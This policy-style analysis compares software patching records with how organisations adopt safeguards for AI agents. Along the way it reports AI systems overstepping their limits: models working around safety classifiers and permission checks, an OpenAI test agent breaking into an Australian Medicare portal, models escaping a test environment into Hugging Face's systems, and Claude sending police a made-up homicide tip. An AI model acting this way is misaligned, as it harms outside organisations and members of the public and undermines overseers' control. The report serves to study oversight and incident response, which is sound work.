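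Other safeguards make an agent more useful because the deployer would not risk using it fully without them. Suppose a firm lets its agent only draft replies, which saves $300 a day. With monitoring that costs $120 a day, the firm feels safe letting the agent send routine replies too, and the saving rises to $500. The firm gains $80 a day before counting any harm that the monitoring prevents. It would lose money only if letting the agent send email raised the remaining risk by more than 0.016 percentage points a day, or about 6% a year. Auto mode may work this way, since a classifier that blocks dangerous actions leaves fewer for a person to approve. Patches rarely offer a gain like this, so forecasts based on patching would underestimate how quickly firms adopt such safeguards.

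Adopting an agent safeguard is also weaker evidence of protection than installing a patch. A patched machine normally stays patched, but a busy manager can turn off human approval and forget to turn it back on. The agent can also undermine a safeguard. In rare cases during internal use, Anthropic found its model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. A survey that counts which deployers have a safeguard could therefore overstate how many it protects.

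David C calls it dangerous to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, because developers may expect a complete fix that never comes. He also fears that organisations will repeat the history of SQL injection. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and such attacks are now rare. He can hold both views because his fear is about how organisations behave, not about the engineering. But the better defaults worked because parameterised queries solved the problem, and vendors of agents have nothing equivalent to build in.

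## Checking the comparison against what organisations do with agents

By late 2026, some direct evidence about agents was available to compare with the patching record. Internet scans show how many copies of agent software lacked a known fix, and AI companies have given dates for the steps they took in response to several agent incidents. The scans are the closest match to the figures from Qualys and Bitsight because they count the same thing. They reveal little about permissions or human approval, which a scanner cannot detect.

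### Agent software in the KEV catalogue

Langflow is a free tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Many deployers run it on their own servers, so they have to install fixes themselves. CISA first added a Langflow flaw to the KEV catalogue on 5 May 2025, 26 days after the flaw was disclosed, according to the *May 7 Advisory* (2025) from Censys, an internet-scanning company. Attackers have since exploited several more Langflow flaws.

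| Langflow flaw | What happened |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Disclosed on 9 April 2025; in the KEV catalogue from 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Disclosed on 17 March 2026; attacks began within a day; in the KEV catalogue |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Reported to Langflow in January 2026; the fix took six months; not yet in the catalogue a week after the first reports of attacks |
| CVE-2026-55255 | In the KEV catalogue from 7 July 2026 |
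| CVE-2026-9198 | In the KEV catalogue from 4 August 2026 |

Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers began scanning for the March flaw about 20 hours after its disclosure and were exploiting it an hour later. A deployer who took nine days to patch, the median in Qualys's data, would have been open to attack for about eight of them. Callahan (2026) reports that federal agencies had three days to patch the July flaw. The security company Field Effect (2026) described the August flaw as part of a chain that could give an attacker control of the server and the credentials stored on it.

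For CVE-2026-5027, most of the known delay came before any deployer could act. The Stack's *langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026) blames Langflow's maintainers, who took six months to acknowledge Tenable's report and release a fix. A deployer who patched only vulnerabilities listed in the KEV catalogue would also have been unpatched during the first week of attacks.

None of this gives a patch rate for Langflow. Censys found 1,156 Langflow servers online in May 2025 but could not see which versions they were running.

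### How many n8n servers had the fix

n8n is an automation platform that organisations use to connect apps and accounts, often for AI agents. In version 1.121.0 its developers fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, which could expose the passwords and keys that n8n stores for other services. They released that version on 18 November 2025, according to *Ni8mare*, an article named after the flaw. They did not publish the flaw itself until 6 January 2026, as Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858)* (2026) records.

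The Shadowserver Foundation is a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. That Friday, 52 days after the fix, it found that more than 105,000 of over 230,000 copies (about 46%) were still vulnerable, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But for the first 49 of those days, their owners had no public warning that the update mattered for security.

n8n users appear to have patched much faster than the organisations in the Apache record, only 12% of which installed a security release within two months. But n8n was a newer product, and anyone who installed it after 18 November probably got the fixed version from the start. If 100,000 of the 230,000 copies were that new, then 105,000 of the 130,000 older ones, or 81%, were still unpatched. Shadowserver's total does not show how old the copies were, so the unpatched share among existing users could be anywhere from 46% to close to the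 88% in the Apache record.

TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reports a later count of nearly 60,000 vulnerable copies. Publicity may have prompted many owners to update or take their servers offline, and changes in how Shadowserver counted could also explain part of the drop. Censys searched for the same outdated versions and found 26,512 hosts, a quarter of Shadowserver's first figure.

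An attacker cannot always break into an unpatched copy. King (2026) reported in *The Ni8mare Test* that the security company Horizon3.ai had checked its customers' systems and found that the flaw affected none of them, even those running vulnerable versions.

### OpenClaw and its default setting

OpenClaw is a popular AI assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts. Its developers fixed three serious flaws on 29 January 2026. Five days later, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted over 17,500 copies that were reachable from the internet and vulnerable to one of those flaws. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, then ran a larger scan, which the press reported on 9 February. According to HEAL Security, 78% of the exposed copies in that scan were still running older versions under the product's former names.

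That share looks slightly worse than the record for ordinary software. In Qualys's 2025 data, about 60% of KEV instances were still open a week after a scanner detected them. But the scan data could not be used to separate companies' agents from hobbyists'. The scan also covered only owners who had left the control panel reachable from the internet, and people that careless about access are probably slow to update too.

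The scan's other percentages are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 exposed copies at 28,663 internet addresses and calls 63% of them vulnerable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an attacker could remotely take control of 12,812 copies, which is 32% of the copies or 45% of the addresses. A forecaster could pick 32%, 45%, 63% or 78% from this one scan, so it is safer not to treat any of them as a patch rate.

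The exposure itself is more useful evidence, because keeping an agent's controls off the public internet is a form of isolation. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenClaw's control panel was reachable from the internet unless the owner restricted it. Restricting it has little downside for anyone who does not need remote access, yet more than 40,000 copies were left unrestricted. As with multi-factor login, many people seem to have kept the vendor's default. Nobody counted the owners who did change the setting, so an adoption rate cannot be calculated here either.

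### Asking deployers about their safeguards

Researchers usually have to ask deployers about permissions, approval and monitoring, and about whether they can switch an agent off, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. A company that requires human approval for 10 of its 50 agents can truthfully answer yes to "Do you require human approval for AI agents?", although the other 40 act without it. Companies that sell security products also sponsor many of these surveys, and they benefit from worrying results.

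Even a well-worded survey measures only what respondents believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the company's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Before Anthropic discovered this, an employee answering a survey would have said in good faith that the tests were isolated.

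A written rule can also have a gap that nobody notices until an agent exposes it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a different test, in which Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive. The rules did not forbid filling in forms, and the model sent a made-up tip to the police. A survey would have recorded this agent as having restricted permissions.

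The share of deployers who report a safeguard is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share with one that works. Asking about practice, such as when someone last switched off a running agent and how long it took, would give a more accurate estimate.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by the Australian government agency Services Australia. OpenAI was testing an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model had trouble finding the figure and gained access that OpenAI had not authorised, according to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical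 records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the response from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes the contacts with the signals agency and OpenAI.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
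| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing the claim and securing the system | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and notify the national signals agency | 88 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

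The longest delay was in discovering the Medicare breach. Nobody was looking for it for roughly the first month, because OpenAI started to review its old test runs only after an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The next 29 days were a delay in deciding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it better to share partial information early (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI's account was still inaccurate after the extra month. Its email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement in late September said the model had retrieved some.

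Services Australia then took five days to confirm the flaw, including a weekend and the day and a half before anyone read the email. Patch history would have predicted this part fairly well. The email waited for a routine check, and then one team had to verify the problem before others could act, much as tasks waited for approvals and reports at the Australian health agency. Five days was quick by the health agency's standards. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

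The patching record is no guide to the first 83 days, because Services Australia had no fix to install and did not know about the flaw. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agency relied on OpenAI, which had caused the harm, to discover and disclose it. Australia is now considering a legal duty to report such incidents.

Searching for them is also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of records, and had notified over 100 organisations around the world. The accountancy firm's agent would leave far fewer records, but the firm would still need a reason to look at them.

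### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny, the model submitted a message saying it might have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

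Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

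For 72 of the 81 days before the police knew, Anthropic had the record of what its model had done, but nobody at the company knew what the record contained. Patch history would not have predicted this delay in finding out, but it does include a similar problem. Before WannaCry, the Department of Health had no formal way to check which trusts had acted on its alerts.

### An incident that the first search missed

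Anthropic took even longer to find another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system in January 2026, during one of the misconfigured hacking tests. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during such a test. The search found three incidents but missed this one because the set left out some transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator.

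Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

| Incident | Delay in knowing | From knowing to telling those affected | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | Services Australia began securing the system four days after the email |
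| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | Anthropic cut off internet access in its tests within 11 days of finding the tip |
| January hacking test | About seven months | Less than six weeks | Anthropic had already stopped its hacking tests in July |

Three incidents are far too few to estimate a rate, and they come from companies that searched their records and published what they found. A patching study can count the flaws still open when it ends, but researchers cannot count incidents that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay before discovery is probably longer than these figures suggest. The delay may also differ for ordinary deployers, because all three agents were in internal tests at AI companies.

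### Fast remedies at Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly once it knew of a problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped its hacking evaluations, and by 27 July it had notified the affected organisations it had identified, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It later paused some training and moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

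This is the opposite of what Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found for web servers, where news of breaches at similar organisations had little effect. A company with only a few close rivals, all under public scrutiny, has more reason to react to a rival's accident than one of 150,000 organisations running Apache does.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several new safeguards, including a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A safeguard like this causes little disruption while nothing goes wrong, because the tests can continue.

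Anthropic's next step was a bigger sacrifice. On 9 October, 11 days after finding the police tip, it announced that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the incidents behind this decision as minimal. Customers use Claude on live websites, so tests without internet access are probably a worse guide to how the models will perform. Anthropic gave up some of its ability to measure and improve its product to prevent harm that would mostly have fallen on others.

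Judging only by what Anthropic gave up by acting, patch history would not have led us to expect that speed. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to finish installing a fix, even though most patches remove nothing useful. But Anthropic was both the vendor and the deployer, so it could switch off access for every test without asking a customer. It also had to explain itself to the police and had briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies. The accountancy firm would face much less outside pressure over an agent that had sent one odd email, and stopping the agent would mean giving up work that its clients were paying for.

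The suspension fits the earlier calculation for safeguards with a recurring cost, in which an organisation adopts the safeguard at once or not at all. It is also temporary, because Anthropic said it would keep the access off only until it had confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic is therefore using an expensive safeguard while it tests a cheaper one. A forecaster measuring adoption would need to record when deployers drop a safeguard as well as when they introduce it.

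## Setting deadlines and notifying owners

Anthropic cut off internet access in its tests without being ordered to. A deployer under less public pressure may need prompting, and patching offers two fairly cheap methods to study. A government can order organisations to fix a flaw by a certain date, or someone can write to tell each owner that their own machine is unsafe. US federal agencies have worked under patch deadlines for years, and researchers have tested individual warnings in randomised experiments.

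### How CISA's deadlines work

In a deadline regime, an authority publishes a list of flaws that must be fixed and a deadline for each. The organisations covered find which of their machines have these flaws, fix them and report back. The authority then checks, for instance by scanning from outside, and decides what to do about those that miss the deadline.

CISA has issued three main directives of this kind. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026) describes a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction" to federal agencies, and US law requires them to comply. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt.

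| Directive | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 19-02 (April 2019) | Critical and high-severity flaws on systems that face the internet | 15 days from detection for critical flaws, 30 for high |
| 22-01 (November 2021) | Every flaw in the KEV catalogue | By default, two weeks from listing for newer flaws and six months for older ones |
| 26-04 (June 2026) | Any flaw with a CVE number, sorted by four tests | From three days to the next system upgrade |

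The first directive relied on severity scores. The second prioritised exploited flaws, but it gave an agency the same time to fix a flaw on a public web server as on a computer that outsiders could not reach. In practice, CISA varied the deadlines by flaw, and Edwards found that from the spring of 2022 it usually allowed three weeks.

Directive 26-04 replaced both. It asks four questions about each flaw on each machine:

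1. Can people outside the agency reach the machine?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so the agency only has to answer the first. The four answers can combine in 16 ways, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts into five tiers.

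| Time allowed | A combination that falls in this tier |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for intruders | All four risk factors are present |
| Three days | The machine is exposed and an automated attack gives total control, but the flaw is not in the KEV catalogue |
| 14 days | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue, but the machine is internal, the attack needs manual work and it gives partial control |
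| 60 days | The machine is internal and the flaw is unlisted, but attackers can automate an attack that gives partial control |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors is present |

Accounts differ on where the boundaries between tiers fall. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said that flaws with three or more risk factors have a three-day deadline, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable's summary puts any KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control in the top tier, even on an internal machine.

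CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That leaves about 39% for the 14-day and 60-day tiers together. Even 1% can be a lot of work, since an agency with 500,000 open instances would have to fix 5,000 of them in three days.

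This design is close to the result of the earlier cost calculation, with almost no wait where the daily risk is high and a long wait where it is low. An agency can also get a later deadline for fixing a server's flaws if it adds other protections, such as taking the server off the public internet.

For the most serious flaws, agencies must now look for signs of an earlier break-in as well as install the fix. Someone who broke in before the patch can usually stay in after it, so an agency that patches on the second day may still have an intruder who got in on the first.

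### Three days in practice

Butera said that CISA had chosen a three-day limit over a 24-hour one because agencies could meet it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could do so, and expected three-day deadlines to come up often. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch.

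Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines in every case, but CISA began using them earlier for KEV flaws. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, in August it gave agencies three days to fix a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server and two weeks to fix a 2015 flaw that helps only an attacker who is already on the machine.

A much larger test in October involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

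| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | CISA urges everyone to install the available fixes and has seen no exploitation |
| 25 October | Several experts have found ways to exploit the flaws |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalogue |
| 29 October | Deadline for federal agencies |

*Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) gives the first date, and *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) gives the others. An agency that patched on the last permitted day had a patch latency of at least eight days, because the three-day deadline ran only from the KEV listing. This delay should shrink once the full timelines apply. If CISA judged that attackers could automate the PHP attack and gain total control, agencies would have three days to patch their public servers without waiting for a KEV listing. The deadline would then have fallen around 24 October, about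 when the first working exploits appeared.

It is hard to judge how well agencies did because, as Greig notes, it was unclear how many federal systems run PHP. Across the whole internet, Censys counted more than 10 million patched services out of 42 million by 27 October, or about 24% in six days. By comparison, organisations in Qualys's 2025 data had closed about 40% of KEV instances a week after detection. The PHP count includes millions of sites on versions so old that their owners probably cannot update them, and it does not treat taking a site offline as a fix, though some governments and businesses did that instead of patching.

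CISA can do little about an agency that misses a deadline. According to SecurityWeek, Directive 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late. In *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), the security executive Denis Calderone asks who will make sure that agencies assess their risks properly after deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget.

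FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, is in a stronger position. In June, FedRAMP (2026) announced that cloud companies must follow its matching rules from 7 December 2026. A company that is not ready can keep its certificate until 7 March 2027 if it follows a corrective plan, which FedRAMP discloses to every agency. After that it loses the certificate. The previous schedule had given companies until January 2028, so the directive brought the final date forward by almost ten months. The rules also tell companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise, so companies cannot gain time by leaving the question open.

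### How much the deadline explains in Bitsight's data

The Bitsight study by Edwards bears on whether deadlines speed up patching. About 35% of the organisations in it had at least one KEV flaw visible from the internet during 2023, and two-thirds of those had more than one. Organisations fixed 40% of KEV flaws by CISA's deadline.

The gap between the medians of 175 days for KEV flaws and 621 for others looks like a success for the catalogue, but part of it is due to severity. Nearly 60% of the KEV flaws that Bitsight could detect were critical, compared with 30% of the others. When Edwards compared flaws of the same severity, the gap became smaller:

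| Severity | How much faster organisations fixed KEV flaws |
|---|---|
| All flaws together | 3.5 times |
| Critical | 2.6 times |
| High | 1.8 times |
| Medium | Almost no difference |

Weighting the last three rows by how common each severity is among KEV flaws gives a ratio of about two, so severity explains a good part of the 3.5.

The deadline cannot be the main cause of the remaining factor of two, because CISA's dates bind only about a hundred agencies and nearly all the organisations in the sample were free to ignore them. These organisations may have reacted to the listing itself, to news of attacks or to a vendor's warning. Fear of ransomware may matter too, since organisations fixed KEV flaws with a known link to it about 2.5 times as fast as other KEV flaws.

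Organisations also tended to fix flaws faster when CISA had set a shorter deadline. This is weak evidence that short deadlines speed up fixes, because CISA chooses them for urgent flaws. Flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely as others to have been used in ransomware. Organisations fixed flaws with six-month deadlines sooner than this pattern would suggest. Most of these were old, so any routine update would have removed them.

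Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is a better test, because both groups faced the same flaws and publicity, but only the agencies had to meet the deadlines. Edwards found that the agencies were 63% more likely to fix a KEV flaw on time, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. These figures are consistent with other organisations fixing about 24% of flaws on time and the agencies fixing about 39%.

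For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the agencies fixed 53.6% on time and the others 34.2%. That 19-point gap is larger than average, but the agencies still missed the deadline for almost half of these flaws.

Some of the 15 points may have nothing to do with deadlines. Edwards found that organisations with more employees fix KEV flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. Agencies also get free scans from CISA, which help them find flaws as well as meet deadlines. For example, if agencies would fix 34% of flaws within the same period without a deadline, and other organisations 24%, the deadline would account for only 5 of the 15 points. One could estimate the deadline's effect by measuring the gap between the two groups on flaws outside the catalogue, where neither had a KEV deadline, and subtracting it from the 15 points. Edwards does not report this comparison, and it would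 be imperfect because directive 19-02 already required agencies to fix many unlisted flaws on internet-facing systems.

Other evidence suggests that the deadline had an effect. Government bodies as a whole, which include state and local governments not bound by the directives, were among the slowest to fix KEV flaws. Being part of government is therefore unlikely to explain why federal agencies did better. Many private companies also use CISA's dates voluntarily, which would make the gap between them and federal agencies smaller than the deadline's full effect.

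How often organisations met the deadline also varied widely from flaw to flaw. They met it more than 60% of the time for BlueKeep, a Windows flaw, but only about 9% for a critical flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and never for 16 of the flaws in the sample. Some of these low rates come from the way Bitsight collected its data. For example, it could not detect one of the 16 until September 2023, so it would have seen only the machines that were still unpatched by then. The 40% figure is probably somewhat too low for the same reason.

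### Writing to each owner

A public deadline shows that a flaw is urgent, but owners may not realise that it affects one of their machines. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues tested the effect of notifying them directly. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. Three weeks after its disclosure, the researchers found about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and randomly split the people responsible for them into two groups. They emailed one group immediately and the other a little over a week later.

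By then, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least some of their machines, compared with 26.8% of the group still waiting for an email. The email raised patching by 12.7 percentage points, or 47%. Because the groups were assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence than the comparison of federal agencies with other organisations. Heartbleed had been in the news worldwide for three weeks, so the email probably worked because it named the recipient's own machines. In the Apache data, the disclosure of a severe flaw raised the share of organisations that updated within three months by only about four percentage points.

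Later trials were less encouraging. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of network operators about less famous problems, such as industrial control systems that anyone could reach from the internet. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contact worked best and raised the rate of repair. But most recipients did nothing, many of the rest fixed only part of the problem, and a second message made no difference.

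Çetin and colleagues tested a stronger kind of notice in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019). They worked with an internet provider to study 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, a program that uses other people's cameras and routers to attack websites. The provider emailed some customers, and cut others off from most of the internet and showed them a page with instructions for removing the infection.

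| Treatment | Infections gone |
|---|---|
| Restricted connection with instructions | 92% within 14 days |
| Email only | No measurable difference from no notice |
| No notice, in the trial and in two other networks | 58% to 74% |

The restriction added roughly 18 to 34 percentage points. Many infections disappeared even when the customer received no notice, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. A customer with an infected camera may notice nothing wrong, since the attacks harm someone else. Server owners facing Heartbleed, by contrast, could lose their own passwords and keys, which may be why an email was enough for some of them.

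### What an agent deadline would need

To set deadlines for agent safeguards, an authority would need a list of known problems, a way to test compliance, an inventory of agents and someone to enforce the deadlines. By December 2026, US agencies had most of these for flaws in agent software such as Langflow. Much less of this exists for permissions, isolation, human approval and monitoring.

| Requirement | For flaws in agent software | For an agent's permissions and supervision |
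|---|---|---|
| List of known problems | CVE records and the KEV catalogue | General guidance, with no shared list of unsafe set-ups |
| Test of compliance | Check the software's version | Check whether a setting is on; much harder to check that it works |
| Inventory | Lists of exposed machines, at least in US agencies | Lists of AI uses in some governments, but rarely of every running agent |
| Enforcer | CISA for agencies, FedRAMP for their cloud suppliers | Regulators for some high-risk uses |

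A list for agents could set out secure settings instead of flaws. In December 2024, CISA's directive 25-01 required federal agencies to apply a set of secure settings to their cloud software by June 2025, and CISA supplied tools to check them. A similar rule for AI agents might be that an agent that reads email from strangers cannot send messages without approval. The accountancy firm could check its set-up against such a rule in minutes.

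However, an inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies (86%) missed that directive's deadline for applying every required setting, and 78 still had not applied them all by February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The missing settings included multi-factor login, the best precedent for a safeguard that takes up users' time. The count may make agencies look worse than they are, because an agency that missed just one setting still counts as a failure. But agencies had six months' notice, a clear list and tools for checking, and only ten more complied in the eight months after the deadline. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

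Enforcement matters more for a safeguard with a recurring cost than for a patch. Suppose the accountancy firm's safeguard costs $200 a day and prevents an expected loss of $100 a day. Obeying the rule then costs the firm a net $36,500 a year. A reminder will not change its decision, because it is skipping the safeguard to save money. If inspectors visit one firm in 20 each year, the penalty has to exceed $36,500 / 0.05 = $730,000 for obeying to be cheaper. If an automatic test covered every firm every year, a penalty just above $36,500 would be enough. A cheap and reliable test can therefore make up for a low penalty.

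Notifications suit safeguards that take little effort to use, such as closing off an OpenClaw control panel from the internet. A scanner can find the open panels, and a message that names the owner's machine might persuade a fair number of owners to act. But a scanner cannot detect that an accountancy firm lets its agent open every client's folder. The vendor might be able to detect this if the agent runs on its servers, so the vendor is better placed to send that warning.

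Keeping an inventory of agents is another difficulty. Directive 26-04 requires agencies to identify and tag every publicly exposed machine and confirm the list every quarter. But an employee can start an agent on a laptop or switch one on inside software the organisation already uses, and neither will show up in an external scan. US agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but an entry for "drafting correspondence" does not show how many agents do this or which folders they can open.

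The deadline period also needs a defined start, because most agent safeguards have no release date to count from. For new agents, it would be simpler to require the safeguard before the agent starts work than to set a deadline. Agents already in use would need a deadline, followed by repeated checks that the safeguard is still on.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

European law contains some of these elements, though neither of the two main acts sets a general deadline for agent safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that sorts an accountancy firm's email would probably not count as high-risk. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027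 for uses such as hiring.

The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and fuller details within 72 hours. These reports could help a deployer whose agent software has a flaw, but the act does not require the deployer to install the fix. Most of the act's other duties, including those on security updates, start in December 2027.

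After the Medicare breach, Australia was still considering a duty to report. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia. A 15-day limit would have cut that by at least 14 days, and a 24-hour limit by 28, if either had applied to an internal test by a foreign company. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before that, because the reporting period starts only when the company knows what happened.

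A reporting duty could even discourage companies from looking, since a company that never reviews its agents' records has nothing to report. Directive 26-04 avoids this problem for the most dangerous flaws by requiring agencies to search for earlier break-ins whether or not they suspect one. An equivalent rule for agents would require companies to keep records of what their agents do and to search those records within a fixed time after someone discovers a new kind of failure. The rule would also have to specify which records to search, to avoid a gap like the one in Anthropic's first search.

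## Making delay costly through liability, disclosure and insurance

An agency that misses one of CISA's deadlines faces little punishment. Another approach lets the organisation set the date but makes delay more expensive. A court or regulator can make the organisation pay for the harm, a disclosure law can force it to tell its customers what happened, and an insurer can raise its premium or refuse part of a claim. Liability and disclosure also move some of the externality back to the organisation that caused it. These methods can work without a list of flaws and dates, which makes them useful for agent safeguards, where no such list exists.

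### Equifax and the cost of a missed patch

In 2017 attackers stole the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications, about two months after a patch came out.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | A patch for the Struts flaw becomes available |
| March | Equifax's security team receives an alert and orders staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours |
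| Mid-May | Attackers break in |
| July | The security team notices suspicious traffic and finds that a database system is still unpatched |

Fortune (2017) gives the dates of the patch and the break-in. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, nobody at Equifax checked that staff had carried out the 48-hour order (FTC, 2019). The agency also says the company had stored administrators' passwords in plain text and had not separated its databases from the rest of the network, so one unpatched system exposed far more than its own contents.

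In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million: $300 million to a fund for the victims, $175 million to states and territories, and $100 million to a federal agency in civil penalties. It might have to add up to $125 million to the fund, for a total of $700 million. The settlement works out to only $4 to $5 for each person affected, but it is far more than the cost of installing a patch.

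A larger penalty probably would not have made Equifax decide to patch sooner, because its security team had already ordered patching within two days. The order failed because nobody followed it up, and the threat of a penalty might still have given senior managers a reason to make sure that someone did. The settlement addresses this lack of follow-up by requiring Equifax to have patching policies, its board to certify the company's compliance every year, and an outside assessor to examine the security programme every two years.

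It is unknown whether the settlement made other companies patch faster. The Apache record ends in 2018, a year too early to show any effect. News of breaches in the same state or industry hardly changed how quickly organisations in that record updated, but those breaches rarely led to a payment this large.

### The Log4j warning

In January 2022 the FTC used the Equifax case to put pressure on other companies. Attackers were exploiting a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records activity inside many other programs. The FTC warned that failing to find and patch copies of Log4j might break the law. It said it would use its "full legal authority" against companies that did not take reasonable steps against this flaw or similar known flaws in future (FTC, 2022).

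The FTC set no deadline, so a company had to guess how much delay would count as unreasonable. This flexibility suits a company with a good reason to wait, but a fixed date may be more useful to a security team that wants a manager to approve a restart.

The FTC's warning came weeks after the flaw had become worldwide news and CISA had ordered federal agencies to fix it, so its effect is hard to measure. One possible test would compare businesses with non-profits, most of which are outside the FTC's reach. If businesses sped up their patching more than non-profits did in January 2022, the threat of legal action would be a plausible reason.

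### When vendor liability helps

Equifax paid as the organisation that ran Struts, but the software's developers paid nothing, which is normal in the United States. Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that US law does not generally make developers compensate others for economic harm from bad code. Many scholars want to change this.

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, used an economic model to compare three ways of putting more of the burden on the vendor. The vendor could pay for customers' losses, pay for their patching, or have to meet a government standard for secure development. The results depend heavily on how often attackers strike before a patch exists. In the long run, when the vendor has time to improve its software, the model gives these results:

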